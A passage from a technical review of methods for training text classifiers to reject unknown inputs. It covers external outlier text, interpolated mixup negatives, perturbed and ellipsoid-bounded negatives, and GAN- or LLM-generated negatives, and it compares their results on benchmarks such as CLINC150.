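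| Known classes | Measure | No negatives | GAN images | GAN images, then real ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | False alarms | 32.3% | 37.3% | 11.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | AUROC | 88.1% | 89.6% | 97.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | False alarms | 66.6% | 66.2% | 49.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | AUROC | 67.2% | 69.3% | 77.9% |

The GAN images helped little, but the real ones helped a lot. The comparison isn't quite even, because the network in the last column had trained on both kinds of image. Lee's team had also tuned its method separately for each set of unknown images, while Hendrycks and colleagues used the default settings and one model for all of them. Their approach is closer to real use, but it may have put the GAN at a disadvantage.

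The team also tried an even simpler kind of synthetic negative, made by distorting known images with noise. The classifier quickly learned to recognise the noise and became no better at detecting anything else.

The comparison used a 2018 image generator, and the team left out text because GANs of that type couldn't reliably produce it. It therefore shows that real photographs were better negatives than that generator's output, but it has little bearing on language models that can write a plausible customer request.

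### Choosing and cleaning external text

The first step is to remove external data that overlaps with the known classes. For their CIFAR classifiers, Hendrycks and colleagues used a collection of 80 million small web images and removed every one that also appears in CIFAR. Text researchers usually choose a corpus built for a different task and assume it does not overlap with the known classes. That assumption is reasonable for film reviews and banking intents, but riskier for a general assistant with 150 intents.

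The next step is to remove differences in format. For a language model that read newspaper text one character at a time, Hendrycks and colleagues converted the Wikipedia text to lower case and deleted any character that never occurred in the known data. Otherwise, the model could have identified a negative from a single unusual character.

The recent intent detector *DROID* takes its external negatives from the questions in SQuAD 2.0, a question-answering dataset, after removing duplicates and filtering by length. Each epoch uses 500 of these questions and 500 interpolated negatives, and negatives make up 20% to 40% of each training batch. As both numbers increased together from 10 to 1,000, the gains levelled off at a few hundred of each. Developers therefore don't need a huge corpus, although this experiment doesn't show how much each type of negative contributed.

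In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) used external negatives with networks that summarise and translate text. Their detector measures how far an input's feature vectors lie from those of the training data, and they trained it with the negatives to make that distance large for unknown inputs. For a summariser of news articles, they took 10,000 negatives from C4, a large collection of web text. With the threshold set to accept 95% of known inputs, the average share of unknown inputs wrongly accepted fell from 4.67% to 0.11%.

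The translation results were less even. With 100,000 negatives from ParaCrawl, a large and varied collection of translated web pages, the average share of unknown inputs wrongly accepted fell from 75.3% to 49.4%. For passages from the Koran it fell from 91.1% to 11.6%, but it rose for two of the eight kinds of unknown text, from 61.6% to 79.8% for medical text and from 89.2% to 95.9% for legal text. Hofmann and colleagues call the choice of external data crucial because it determines the shape of the boundary between known and unknown. They point out that a large, varied corpus isn't always available, for example when the source language is not widely spoken.

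### Negatives that are too easy to recognise

A customer's message to a bank is usually a question or a complaint in the first person, while a Wikipedia sentence states a fact in the third person. A network could do very well on the negatives by learning that difference alone. It would then give high confidence to a mortgage request, because the request has the same form as other customer messages. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) makes this objection about images, arguing that a detector trained on negatives from a different dataset tends to overfit to the differences between the datasets, so it may not recognise new classes reliably.

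Hendrycks and colleagues had already warned that a network may find easy cues that separate the known data from the external data. They reported that preprocessing the external text to resemble the known data improved detection significantly, so their remedy is to clean external data more carefully. The test results give them some support, because a detector that could only recognise Wikipedia would not have detected restaurant reviews and emails.

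This support is weaker than it looks, because one of the ten "unknown" sets for the SST classifier of film reviews was IMDB, which also consists of film reviews labelled positive or negative. Under this report's definition of an unknown class, the IMDB reviews belong to the known classes, and the classifier should have labelled them. With IMDB as the unknown set, false alarms fell from 83.1% to 32.6%, so the network became much better at rejecting film reviews from a different dataset. This counted as a success in the 2018 evaluation, but in use it would be a mistake, like rejecting the business reviews in the experiment by Arora and colleagues.

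Li and colleagues found a related drawback with images. Outlier exposure lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy by more than 10% when they tested it on known categories under unfamiliar conditions. They accept that outlier exposure improves the detection of new categories on most benchmarks, although not when the unknown inputs are handwritten digits.

Developers can reduce the problem by choosing external text in the same form as the known inputs. The SQuAD questions in *DROID* match customer queries better than encyclopedia sentences do, because the network can't separate them from the queries just by detecting a question. But they are about general knowledge, whereas the unsupported requests that are hardest for a bank's assistant to recognise are about banking.

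## The view that unknowns can be imitated by mixing known classes

Zhan and colleagues based their method on the resemblance between unsupported and supported requests. They hypothesise that the difficult unknowns lie close to the known classes in feature space, so a point partway between two known classes can stand in for an unknown. Making such a point only requires averaging two vectors that the network has already computed, with no new sentences or second dataset.

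The averaging resembles *mixup* (2017), an older technique that blends two training examples and their labels to improve a classifier's accuracy on the known classes. A mixture of 70% lost card and 30% exchange rate has a target of 0.7 for the first class and 0.3 for the second, which encourages the network's output to change in a straight line between training examples. *Manifold Mixup* (2018) applies the same idea to the vectors inside the network. Zhan and colleagues also average vectors, but they label every blend "unknown", whatever the proportions, instead of assigning it partly to each class.

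### The algorithm

Each training step works as follows:

1. Pass a batch of known examples and external negatives through BERT, which turns each text into a vector of 768 numbers.
2. Pick two known examples from different classes at random. Call their vectors h_α and h_β, and draw a weight θ from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1.
3. Compute θ · h_β + (1 − θ) · h_α and label the result "unknown". Repeat until the batch has about four interpolated negatives for every known example and every external negative, for instance 400, 100 and 100.
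4. Feed all the vectors to a small classifier with K+1 outputs, compute the cross-entropy loss, and adjust the weights of both the classifier and BERT.

In use, the system picks the class with the highest of the K+1 outputs, so developers don't have to choose a threshold. Zhan and colleagues chose the 1:1:4 ratio by trial and error, within the memory limits of their graphics card.

### Results on CLINC150

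The team compared this method with five BERT-based detectors trained only on known data. The strongest on CLINC150 trains an ordinary classifier and then applies the local outlier factor, a standard algorithm that flags points in unusually sparse neighbourhoods. The table lists percentages for that detector first and for Zhan and colleagues' method second.

| Intents known | Accuracy over K+1 classes | F1 on the unknown class | Average F1 on known classes |
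|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 76.50 / 88.44 | 83.04 / 92.35 | 67.34 / 80.43 |
| 50% | 82.47 / 88.33 | 84.19 / 90.30 | 82.84 / 86.54 |
| 75% | 86.26 / 88.08 | 83.12 / 86.28 | 89.61 / 89.46 |

The gains are largest when few intents are known, which is the usual situation for a new assistant.

The comparison omits a stronger method, the adaptive decision boundary of Zhang, Xu and Lin, which learns a sphere around each known class and rejects anything outside all of them. *Open World Classification with Adaptive Negative Samples* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2023) lists its accuracy as 87.59%, 86.54% and 86.32% in the same three settings. Zhan and colleagues do one or two points better with the help of external text. Without that text, their accuracy with half the intents known is 83.12%, lower than that of the spheres. When *DROID* compared the two methods, the spheres did better on all three datasets.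 Interpolated negatives are therefore much better than a simple detector on CLINC150, but the evidence that they beat the best methods without negatives is weak.

### A worked example

Suppose feature vectors have only two numbers, with lost-card requests centred on (1, 0) and exchange-rate requests on (0, 1). Mixing the two centres with θ at 0.5 gives (0.5, 0.5), which is 0.71 from each. Raising the lost-card centre's weight to 0.95 gives (0.95, 0.05), which is only 0.07 from that centre. If genuine lost-card requests typically lie about 0.14 from their centre, this negative is labelled "unknown" even though it is closer to the centre than most of them.

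Such cases are common, because a uniform θ falls within 0.1 of 0 or 1 in a fifth of draws. Each of those draws produces a point within about 0.14 of a class centre. Zhan and colleagues compare these points to support vectors, the examples nearest a support vector machine's boundary, which determine where it lies. They argue that these harder negatives could help train a more discriminative classifier.

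If we add a third known class, failed top-ups, centred on (0.5, 0.45), its centre is only 0.05 from the midpoint of the first two classes. The classifier therefore receives nearly identical vectors under two labels, "failed top-up" for the real requests and "unknown" for the blends. About 19% of the draws between the first two centres land within 0.14 of the third.

Guo, Mao and Zhang (2018) call this kind of collision "manifold intrusion" in *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization*. In their example, averaging images of a handwritten 1 and a handwritten 5 gives something that looks like an 8. Ordinary mixup labels it half 1 and half 5, and they prove that no classifier can satisfy both that label and the labels of the real 8s. The same conflict arises when the blend is labelled "unknown". Collisions are probably rarer in 768 dimensions than in two, because there is far more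 space for a line to pass around a third class. Even so, Zhan and colleagues suspect that collisions contributed to a sharp drop in accuracy when they used 5,000 interpolated negatives per batch.

### Where the unknowns lie

Zhan and colleagues tested their premise only indirectly, by measuring the accuracy of the finished classifier. A point between two known classes could equally be an ambiguous known request. *Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems* (2026) illustrates this with four intents in two dimensions. One query falls between "Uber" and "Traffic" because it overlaps with both, while a query from outside the system's domain falls at the edge of a single intent, "Balance".

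Errors on real data also suggest that many near unknowns resemble one known class rather than a blend of two. In *Learning to Classify Open Intent via Soft Labeling and Manifold Mixup* (2022), Cheng, Jiang and colleagues trained a classifier on four of the seven intents in SNIPS, a dataset of requests to a voice assistant. The classifier assigned 123 unknown requests to two of the four known intents. It also mistook a request to add a song to a playlist for a request to play music, and a request to find a film by title for a question about screenings. A negative sample halfway between playing music and finding a screening would do little to correct either mistake.

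Interpolated negatives are also limited to the convex hull of the known feature vectors. This is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the vectors, like the area inside a rubber band stretched around pins on a board. It consists of all weighted averages of the vectors with non-negative weights that sum to one, and every interpolated negative is such an average. *DROID* describes interpolated negatives as lying outside the convex hull of the known clusters. They can lie outside the hull of each separate class, as (0.5, 0.5) does in the two-class example, but never outside the hull of all the classes together.

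It follows that no interpolated negative has a more extreme value on any feature than the known examples do. In the two-class example, all the averages of the two centres lie on the line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). A classifier can fit them by looking only at the first coordinate minus the second, which is 1 for lost card, −1 for exchange rate and 0 at the midpoint. Suppose it accepts a request as lost card when the difference exceeds 0.8 and as exchange rate when it is below −0.8. It then handles three unknown requests as follows:

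- A mortgage request at (0, 0), with no sign of either topic, has a difference of 0. The classifier correctly rejects it, even though no negative lies nearby.
- An unknown request at (2, 0) has a difference of 2, so the classifier accepts it as lost card.
- Suppose there is a third feature, which is near zero for all known requests. A request to order a card for a child might lie at (1, 0, 3). The difference is 1, so the classifier again answers "lost card".

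The first case shows that interpolated negatives can help a classifier recognise some unknowns outside the region the negatives cover. The other two show that this benefit depends on which features the classifier happens to use, because no negative penalises it for ignoring the other features.

The number of known classes also matters. Five known classes give only ten pairs to mix, and their centres span at most four directions of the feature space. This may be why the method does poorly on StackOverflow when 25% of the classes, or five topics, are known. Zhan and colleagues report an accuracy of 68.74% in that setting, against 86.72% for the spheres of Zhang, Xu and Lin. With 15 known topics, and so 105 pairs, the gap shrinks to about one point. This fits the geometric explanation, but the share of unknown inputs in the test set also falls as more topics become known, which could explain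 some of the narrowing.

### What training the encoder adds

The worked example keeps the class centres fixed, but Zhan and colleagues train BERT along with the classifier, so the centres move. When an interpolated negative has a high loss, the correction passes back to the two sentences it was made from, in proportion to θ and 1 − θ. BERT can reduce the loss by drawing each class into a tighter cluster, so fewer blends land among real examples, or by moving failed top-ups off the line between lost cards and exchange rates. In Zhan and colleagues' two-dimensional plot of the CLINC150 test queries, the known classes are tighter and the unknown queries are further from them than after ordinary training.

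Joint training moves the classes, but their averages still stay inside the hull, so the same limit applies. It also gives BERT no direct evidence about unknown sentences, because an interpolated negative is a vector with no corresponding text. BERT could therefore still map the request for a child's card into the lost-card cluster. Averaging known classes also can't supply features that the network never learned, such as those separating dogs from cats in the experiment by Li and colleagues.

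Zawbaa, Rashwan and colleagues (2024) use the same averages in *Improved Out-of-Scope Intent Classification with Dual Encoding and Threshold-based Re-Classification*, but with frozen encoders. They join the outputs of two sentence encoders into a vector of 1,280 numbers and average those vectors. Training therefore cannot move a known class that lies between two others in this space. *DROID*, the later version of the same system, first passes each encoder's output through trainable layers and averages the resulting vectors of 512 numbers, so training can still rearrange the classes. Both systems also reject any input whose top probability is below 0.7, which can catch some unknowns that the negatives do not cover.

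A better feature space can greatly improve results even when the negatives are made in the same way. One of the two encoders in *DROID* learns by reconstructing damaged sentences. With 25% of the Banking intents known, replacing a general-purpose version of that encoder with one adapted to unlabelled CLINC150 queries raised average F1 on the known classes from 65.61% to 90.82%, and F1 on the unknown class from 89.84% to 95.55%.

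### Soft labels and blends near the middle

Cheng and colleagues use interpolated negatives without any external text. They first train BERT on the known classes, then freeze all but its last layer and train a (K+1)-way classifier. To make a negative, they blend the representations of two examples just before the last layer and pass the result through it. Because that layer is nonlinear, these negatives can fall outside the convex hull of the final feature vectors.

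They also change the labels of the known examples. A lost-card request has a target of 0.7 for "lost card" and 0.3 for "unknown", while each blend has a target of 1 for "unknown". On CLINC150, the method reached accuracies of 91.25%, 89.04% and 88.88% when 25%, 50% and 75% of the intents were known, respectively. In every setting, these were higher than the accuracies Zhan and colleagues reported.

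The soft labels account for most of this. With 25% of the intents known, removing the blends lowered accuracy only to 89.84%, while removing the soft labels lowered it to 84.78%. With half known, the figures were 88.35% and 63.84%. Soft labels can teach a classifier to reject inputs without any negatives. If the "unknown" output stays near 0.3, the known classes share the remaining 0.7, and "unknown" is chosen whenever the top class has less than 43% of that share. The labels thus build in a kind of threshold. They must also have another effect, because a plain threshold of 0.5 on an ordinary classifier had an accuracy of only 47.02% in the same comparison. Cheng and colleagues suggest that soft labels make the network less overconfident.

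They also varied α, the parameter of the beta distribution from which they draw the mixing weight. When α is 1, the draw is uniform, as in Zhan and colleagues' method. Larger values make weights near 0.5 more likely, and smaller values make weights near 0 or 1 more likely. The second column below follows from the formula for the distribution, and the results are for CLINC150 with 25% of the intents known.

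| α | Draws within 0.1 of an end | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 81.50% | 15.08% |
| 1 | 20% | 90.22% | 69.78% |
| 2 | 5.6% | 91.25% | 80.04% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 91.85% | 79.79% |

The classifier in the top row performed worse than its accuracy suggests, because one that rejected everything would score 80% on this test. Its macro-F1 of 15.08% means that it had nearly stopped recognising the known intents. These results count against the argument that blends close to a known class are the most useful.

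Soft labels probably make the damage worse. Suppose negatives make up a fraction f of the training weight at some point in feature space, and the rest comes from one known class. With ordinary labels, an ideal classifier rejects the point when f exceeds 50%. With soft labels, its "unknown" output is f + 0.3(1 − f) and its known output is 0.7(1 − f), so it rejects the point when f exceeds 29%. Zhan and colleagues use ordinary labels and train all of BERT, so uniform draws may harm their classifier less than they harmed this one.

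### Negatives around a single class

If an unknown request usually resembles one known class, it makes sense to place negatives all around that class, including on the sides that face away from the others. Bai and colleagues do this by perturbing known examples. They train an ordinary classifier first, then add a separate yes-or-no detector for each known class. To make a negative for the lost-card detector, they add random noise to the feature vector of a lost-card request. They then shift the result in the direction that raises the detector's confidence that it is a lost-card request, and rescale it so that it lies between 8 and 16 units from the original. The lower limit keeps the negative from being too similar to a real request, and the upper limit keeps it from being too easy. Each detector also uses examples from all the other known classes as negatives. The system rejects an input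 when no detector accepts it.

The nudging mattered little. On CLINC150 with 25% of the intents known, the detectors reached an accuracy of 57.05% without synthetic negatives and 90.37% with random noise alone. Enforcing the distance limits raised this to 92.02%, and adding the nudging raised it to 92.32%. Random noise is generated without regard to where the other classes lie. With 38 known classes, the lines between class centres span at most 37 of the 768 directions in the feature space, so most of the noise points in other directions. The large gain from noise is therefore good evidence that negatives needn't lie between classes to be useful.

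Without using any external text, this method had a higher accuracy than Zhan and colleagues reported in all nine settings across CLINC150, Banking and StackOverflow. On StackOverflow with five known topics, its accuracy was 90.88%, compared with their 68.74%. The negatives may not explain the whole improvement, because the design of the detector also differs. When Bai and colleagues trained a classifier with a single extra output on their negatives, its accuracy on Banking with 25% of the intents known was 57.07%, compared with 80.11% for the separate detectors. They suggest that it is hard for one output to cover unknown requests on many themes.

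Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) return to mixing in *Ellipsoid-Based Decision Boundaries for Open Intent Classification*. Their system, EliDecide, averages three examples from different classes, using random weights drawn so that one example usually dominates and most blends stay close to one class. The blends help set the size and shape of an ellipsoid around each known class, rather than training an extra output. A known example outside its class's ellipsoid pushes the boundary outwards, while a blend inside or near the ellipsoid pulls it inwards.

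Because an ellipsoid is closed, EliDecide can reject the unknown at (2, 0) even if no negative lies near it. The negatives are needed only to set how far the boundary extends, which is much easier than representing every unknown. They still matter a lot: on CLINC150 with 25% of the intents known, macro-F1 was 84.48% with the blends and 37.42% with an older loss that adjusts the boundary using known examples alone. Accuracy in the three settings was 92.57%, 90.56% and 88.98%, while the spheres of Zhang, Xu and Lin reached 89.03%, 87.21% and 86.85% in the same comparison.

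Zou and colleagues also varied how evenly the three weights were spread. This made almost no difference over a wide range, even when nearly all the weight fell on one class, but performance on StackOverflow dropped sharply when the weights became almost equal. The blends then gathered in the gaps between classes and barely tightened the boundaries. Cheng and colleagues instead found that blends near the middle worked best. The difference probably comes from how each system uses its negatives. A blend that falls among real lost-card requests can cause a (K+1)-way classifier to reject those requests, whereas in EliDecide the real requests push the boundary back out.

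### Outliers beyond the classes

*Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (Karzanov and Detyniecki, 2026), a paper on images, looks for negatives outside the known classes, in directions where the known examples hardly vary, instead of mixing those classes. For each class, it finds these directions with principal component analysis, which ranks directions by how much the data vary along them. The method starts at the class's centre and moves along a low-variance direction until the point is stranger than 95% of a held-out set of known examples, but no stranger than 99% of them. The measure of strangeness gives more weight to distance in directions where the class varies less. Training then pushes the energy of these points above that of the known examples.

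In the earlier example, this procedure could place a negative at (1, 0, 0.5), which differs from a lost-card request only on the third feature. No average of known requests would produce that point, because the third feature is near zero for all of them. Karzanov and Detyniecki argue that points beyond a class need attention because an ordinary classifier often assigns them to that class with high confidence. Negatives between two classes mostly affect the boundary between those classes and do not bound either class on its far side.

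They tested the method on four image datasets whose unknowns came from the same domain as the known classes, such as unfamiliar dog breeds. Its average AUROC was 93.47%, compared with 84.64% for a network trained without negatives and 86.21% for an earlier method that samples from the edges of a bell-shaped distribution fitted to each class. On the dog breeds, the two kinds of negatives scored almost the same, at 99.55% and 99.25%. The experiments did not include interpolated negatives or text, so they show that outliers beyond the classes can help with near unknowns, but not that such outliers would beat mixing on customer requests.

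## The view that a text generator should write the unknowns

Xu and colleagues argue that negatives should be texts that a user might send about categories the classifier has never learned, and that a language model can write them. For the bank's assistant, one such negative would be a request for a mortgage in an ordinary customer's words. No customer will send an interpolated negative, such as an average of two feature vectors, and few will send an external one, such as a sentence from an encyclopedia.

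They require a useful negative to be plausible, meaning it resembles the training data on the surface, and semantically novel, meaning it belongs to a category outside the known ones. In their view, text from an unrelated dataset is not plausible. Mixup doesn't produce semantically novel examples, because recombining known examples may change how the inputs look but doesn't create a new category.

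If the generated negatives are plausible, the network cannot recognise them by form alone, as it can with encyclopedia sentences, so the network has to learn something about the category. Generated text also passes through the whole network, unlike an averaged vector, so it can train the encoder on the wording of a mortgage request.

Xu and colleagues tested Wikipedia text but not interpolated negatives, so their argument against mixing is untested. Bai and colleagues' noisy feature vectors don't belong to any category either, yet they greatly improved accuracy. Novelty may still matter more for unknowns that differ from a known class by a single word.

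Automatically generating text that was both plausible and novel used to be difficult. Every pixel of an image can change slightly without changing what the image shows, but text has no equivalent small change. Replacing one word of "cancel my card" can produce another supported request, an unsupported one or nonsense.

### Generators trained on known requests

Zheng, Chen and Huang (2019), in *Out-of-domain Detection for Natural Language Understanding in Dialog Systems*, built an early generator of this kind. They wanted negatives that share phrases with supported requests, because those unknowns are the hardest to detect. Their example is a phone without Bluetooth whose owner says "Turn on the Bluetooth please". Many supported requests have the form "Turn on ... please", so an ordinary classifier may accept the Bluetooth request with high confidence.

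GANs had worked well for images, but a sentence is a series of separate word choices, and the corrections that train a generator can't pass back through such a choice. Zheng and colleagues therefore placed the GAN inside an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses a sentence into a list of numbers, called a latent code, and a decoder reconstructs the sentence from it. Three more networks work with these codes:

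- A generator turns random noise into an artificial latent code, which the decoder converts into a sentence.
- A discriminator learns to tell artificial codes from those of real requests. The generator trains to make the two indistinguishable, so its sentences come to resemble known requests.
- An auxiliary classifier learns the known intents. The generator also trains to increase the entropy of this classifier's output, −Σ p_k log p_k, which is highest when every intent has the same probability.

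To train the generator through the decoder, the team replaced each chosen word with an average of all the word vectors, weighted by the decoder's probabilities. They then generated as many negatives as there were known examples and trained an intent classifier to give every class equal probability on them, much as in outlier exposure.

They tested the classifier on CLINC150's out-of-scope queries, with all 150 intents known, and on Chinese requests to Samsung's Bixby assistant. For Bixby, the unknowns were either requests from 310 hidden intents or chit-chat and nonsense from real users. The table gives AUROC. The scrambled negatives are known requests with about half their words randomly replaced.

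| Unknown inputs | No negatives | Scrambled requests | Generated | Generated, with unlabelled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 out-of-scope queries | 92.9% | 94.0% | 95.4% | 95.8% |
| Bixby, hidden intents | 72.7% | 73.2% | 73.8% | 75.9% |
| Bixby, chit-chat and nonsense | 88.4% | 96.3% | 98.5% | 98.6% |

The generated negatives helped most with chit-chat, where scrambled requests already worked well. They added about one point on the hidden intents, the kind of unknown the method was designed for. ODIN, a detector that needs no negatives and only adjusts how it uses the classifier's output, reached 95.1% on CLINC150, so the generator's advantage there was also small.

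Generated sentences such as "Please obtain French", "What meetings can I schedule there" and "I'd like to include the email my my dinner" suggest why. The generator had learned the phrases of supported requests, how to join them more or less grammatically, and which combinations the auxiliary classifier could not classify confidently. Its vocabulary came from the known training data, so if no known request contained the word "mortgage", no generated sentence could contain it either.

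The entropy target also steers the generator away from some of the most harmful unknowns, because it favours sentences that already confuse the classifier. A bank needs its assistant to reject unknowns that don't confuse the classifier, such as the question about a water bill's due date, which Zhang and colleagues' classifier confidently mislabelled. A generator that wrote that question would incur a high loss, because the auxiliary classifier would probably be confident about it too.

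The last column of the table shows the effect of adding information from outside the known classes. The team also trained the autoencoder and the discriminator on unlabelled requests, including 20,000 from Bixby's user logs. AUROC on the hidden intents rose by two points, a larger gain than the generator had given without the logs. After this training on the unlabelled CLINC150 queries, the generator produced sentences such as "How do you divided for pork", which contain phrases from unsupported requests.

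In *OodGAN*, Marek, Auvray and colleagues (2021) removed the autoencoder. Their generator writes a request one word at a time and learns by reinforcement learning, with rewards for each finished sentence. The discriminator's reward is higher for sentences that resemble known requests, and an intent classifier's reward is higher for sentences on which its prediction has high entropy. The team alternated between the two rewards because adding them sometimes made the generator repeat a single sentence. They also discarded duplicates and any output too close to a known request.

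On ROSTD, a dataset of requests about alarms, reminders and the weather, the negatives cut the share of known requests wrongly flagged as unknown from 8.1% to 2.6%, with the threshold set to catch 95% of the unknown requests. Those unknowns were deliberately unlike the known requests, such as "Where do pineapples grow". On CLINC150, the share wrongly flagged fell only from 28.1% to 26.1%. The generator had again learned to rearrange its input, as in "Do I need to pack to Galway this umbrella".

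Marek and colleagues also tried to reproduce the earlier system from its published description, because its code was not available. On CLINC150 their version had an AUROC of 88.8%, lower than both their own classifier without any negatives (90.9%) and the 95.4% that Zheng and colleagues reported. They blamed the autoencoder, which reconstructed only 0.37% of the words correctly. An autoencoder that bad would produce mostly noise, so the failure mainly shows that the method is difficult to train.

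Another early approach used no generator. In *Contextual Out-of-Domain Utterance Handling with Counterfeit Data Augmentation*, Lee and Shalyminov (2019) took a user's sentence from one point in a dialogue, inserted it at another and labelled it out of domain. These negatives, too, contained only what users had already asked. They are wrong only in their new context, so they can teach a system that tracks the conversation but not one that classifies each message separately. On restaurant dialogues, where the unknowns were requests from other domains, F1 on the unknowns was 73.4%.

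### Novelty Prompting

A large language model has been trained on text about mortgages, even if no labelled request mentions them. Xu and colleagues make use of this in Novelty Prompting, where they prompt a model to name new categories and then to generate examples of each. They used GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, for the names and GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, for the examples. Both are much weaker than current models.

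Suppose a news classifier knows the categories "world", "sports" and "business", and "science and technology" is hidden for the test. The method then works as follows:

1. Give GPT-3 the instruction "Generate a diverse list of news genres", followed by the three known names as the start of a list. GPT-3 continues the list with names such as "entertainment".
2. Repeat this five times and pool the names, because a single list tends to stay within one narrow group of categories.
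3. Delete the name of the hidden class, in case GPT-3 saw the dataset during its own training. Also delete synonyms of the known names, using a thesaurus.
4. Pick one of the remaining names at random. Show GPT-J one labelled headline from each known category, followed by the new name, and have it write a headline to match.
5. Repeat the fourth step until there are 100,000 examples, then train the classifier on them.

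The fourth step includes known headlines to make the output plausible and the new name to make it novel. The classifier was BERT, trained with the team's contrastive confidence loss, which tolerates some generated examples that belong to known classes.

The thesaurus removed about a fifth of the names for emotions and question types. It worked less well for news topics, where categories can overlap without being synonyms, and removed only 2% of those names. Larson and colleagues had dealt with the narrowness problem in a similar way when they collected out-of-scope queries from people, taking at most four queries from each topic prompt.

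The team used four datasets. For three, they hid one class at a time and averaged the results. For TACRED, which labels the relation between two people, places or organisations in a sentence, they kept the six largest classes and hid the other 35. The table gives AUROC. The best earlier method on average was kFolden. It combines several classifiers, each trained with one known class left out.

| Dataset | What the classes are | No negatives | kFolden | Novelty Prompting |
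|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-10 | Types of question | 76.6% | 84.7% | 90.8% |
| AGNews | News topics | 76.4% | 72.5% | 82.6% |
| Emotion | Emotions in tweets | 85.0% | 85.3% | 93.4% |
| TACRED | Relations | 46.3% | 53.1% | 50.9% |
| Average | | 71.1% | 73.9% | 79.4% |

The average gain is 5.5 points over kFolden and about 3.6 points over the best earlier method on each dataset. Average accuracy on the known classes was 96.3% with negatives and 96.4% without them.

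Novelty Prompting scored close to chance on TACRED. Xu and colleagues suspect that the classifier relies on the types of the two entities. If every training sentence that pairs a person with a company belongs to one relation, the classifier may assign that relation to any such pair. Even real examples of the hidden relations, used with the same loss, raised AUROC only to 63.1%.

To find out which part of the method mattered, the team kept the loss fixed and changed the negatives. These are averages over the four datasets:

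| Negatives | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 71.1% |
| Wikipedia text | 74.1% |
| Generated from an instruction alone | 74.6% |
| Generated from an instruction and one example per known class | 77.9% |
| Novelty Prompting | 79.4% |
| Generated from the true names of the hidden classes | 80.6% |
| Real examples of the hidden classes | 88.0% |

Text generated from an instruction alone, such as "Generate a news headline", was barely more useful than Wikipedia text. Adding known examples to the prompt improved the result by 3.3 points, and asking for new categories by name added another 1.5. These results support the plausibility condition more than the novelty condition, but the two aren't fully separate, because a model that writes in the style of the training data will sometimes produce a headline from a new category even when the prompt doesn't request one.

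The method also works without GPT-3. When GPT-J supplied the names as well, the average AUROC was 78.7%, though GPT-J had to write 100 lists instead of five, and the team discarded any name that contained punctuation. Larger generators tended to write more useful examples, but even one with 125 million parameters helped. On all four datasets, 1,000 examples rather than 100,000 were enough to make the classifier better at deciding when to withhold an answer.

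Larger classifiers gained less from the negatives generated by Novelty Prompting. Without any negatives, the large version of RoBERTa was already better than BERT at withholding answers.

### Describing the unknown in the prompt

Abbas and colleagues used a newer generator, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 trained to follow instructions. They told it what kind of text to write instead of letting it name new categories. The prompts named the same kinds of text that appeared in the tests, so these experiments show how well a model can imitate a known target rather than guess an unknown one.

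For near unknowns, they used a single prompt. When the known data were the toxic and non-toxic online comments, they included some of the comments in the prompt and asked the model for film reviews, positive or negative to match the comments' labels. The known examples guided the style, as in Novelty Prompting.

Online comments would be a poor guide to far unknowns such as school maths problems, so the team used two prompts. In the first, they asked the model for ten varied problems on topics from arithmetic to probability. In the second, they showed it five of the results and asked for five more in the same form, with worked solutions. They then discarded texts that were malformed, repetitive, too long or too short.

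The detector was a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, trained as a (K+1)-way classifier with two known classes. The known data came either from the online comments or from BeaverTails, a collection of prompts and responses sorted by type of harm. On BeaverTails, the classifier had to separate safe exchanges from ones about unethical but non-violent behaviour. For comparison, the team trained the same detector on a similar number of real examples of the unknown data. The table gives FPR95, the share of unknown inputs wrongly accepted. The "no negatives" column shows the best of four scores computed from an ordinary classifier.

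| Known data | Unknown inputs | No negatives | Generated | Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | Maths problems (GSM8K) | 96.36% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Comments | Python problems (MBPP) | 80.80% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Comments | Film reviews (SST-2) | 61.89% | 10.16% | 0.055% |
| Comments | Statements about minorities (ToxiGen) | 83.83% | 12.66% | 4.79% |
| BeaverTails | Maths problems (GSM8K) | 24.49% | 0.00% | 0.23% |
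| BeaverTails | Python problems (MBPP) | 34.60% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| BeaverTails | Sexual content, drugs and weapons | 89.71% | 55.78% | 22.00% |
| BeaverTails | Discrimination and hate speech | 91.67% | 66.38% | 50.56% |

On the far unknowns, training on generated text worked as well as training on real examples, and much better than training without negatives. The generator didn't have to be very good to achieve this, because a maths problem differs from an online comment in so many ways that even a rough imitation has enough of those differences to train the classifier.

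Near unknowns are a harder test, and on them generated text did much better than no negatives but clearly worse than real examples. The detector trained on generated reviews accepted about one real film review in ten, while the one trained on real reviews accepted about one in 1,800. Abbas and colleagues say only their method came close to the detector trained on real data, but the gap between the two, 55.78% against 22.00%, is large.

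On the same BeaverTails pair, accuracy on the known classes fell from 83.5% for the ordinary classifier to 68.9% for the one trained with generated negatives. Training with real examples also lowered it, to 73.5%, so much of the loss probably comes from the similarity between different kinds of harmful exchange.

The ToxiGen result needs a different caution because the dataset consists of toxic and harmless statements, so many of its "unknown" inputs fit the known labels. Of the 86 statements that the detector wrongly accepted and called toxic, 77 really were toxic, and a content moderator would want them labelled that way. Also, a language model wrote the statements, which may have made them easier for another model to imitate.

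Abbas and colleagues also tested whether the detector could reduce a classifier's errors by setting aside doubtful inputs. They mixed the comments with ToxiGen statements and set aside the fifth of all inputs that looked most like unknowns. This removed 60% of the unknown statements, while one of the scores without negatives removed 34%. On the BeaverTails pairs, setting inputs aside by the ordinary classifier's top probability gave a lower overall error rate than using the detector. When the unknowns were sexual content, drugs and weapons, top probability removed 27% of them, compared with the detector's 44%, but it also removed many known inputs on which the classifier had low confidence. Training on generated negatives helps a network recognise unknown inputs, but it doesn't help identify known inputs on which the network's confidence is low.

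In the team's reward model experiment, generated negatives did almost as well as real ones, as reported above. The model picked the better of two answers 98% of the time in chat but only 58% of the time on reasoning tasks, where guessing would give 50%. A developer who can detect reasoning tasks could therefore ignore the model's scores on them. These tasks were maths and programming problems, another case of far unknowns, so the near-equal performance of generated and real negatives fits the results in the table.

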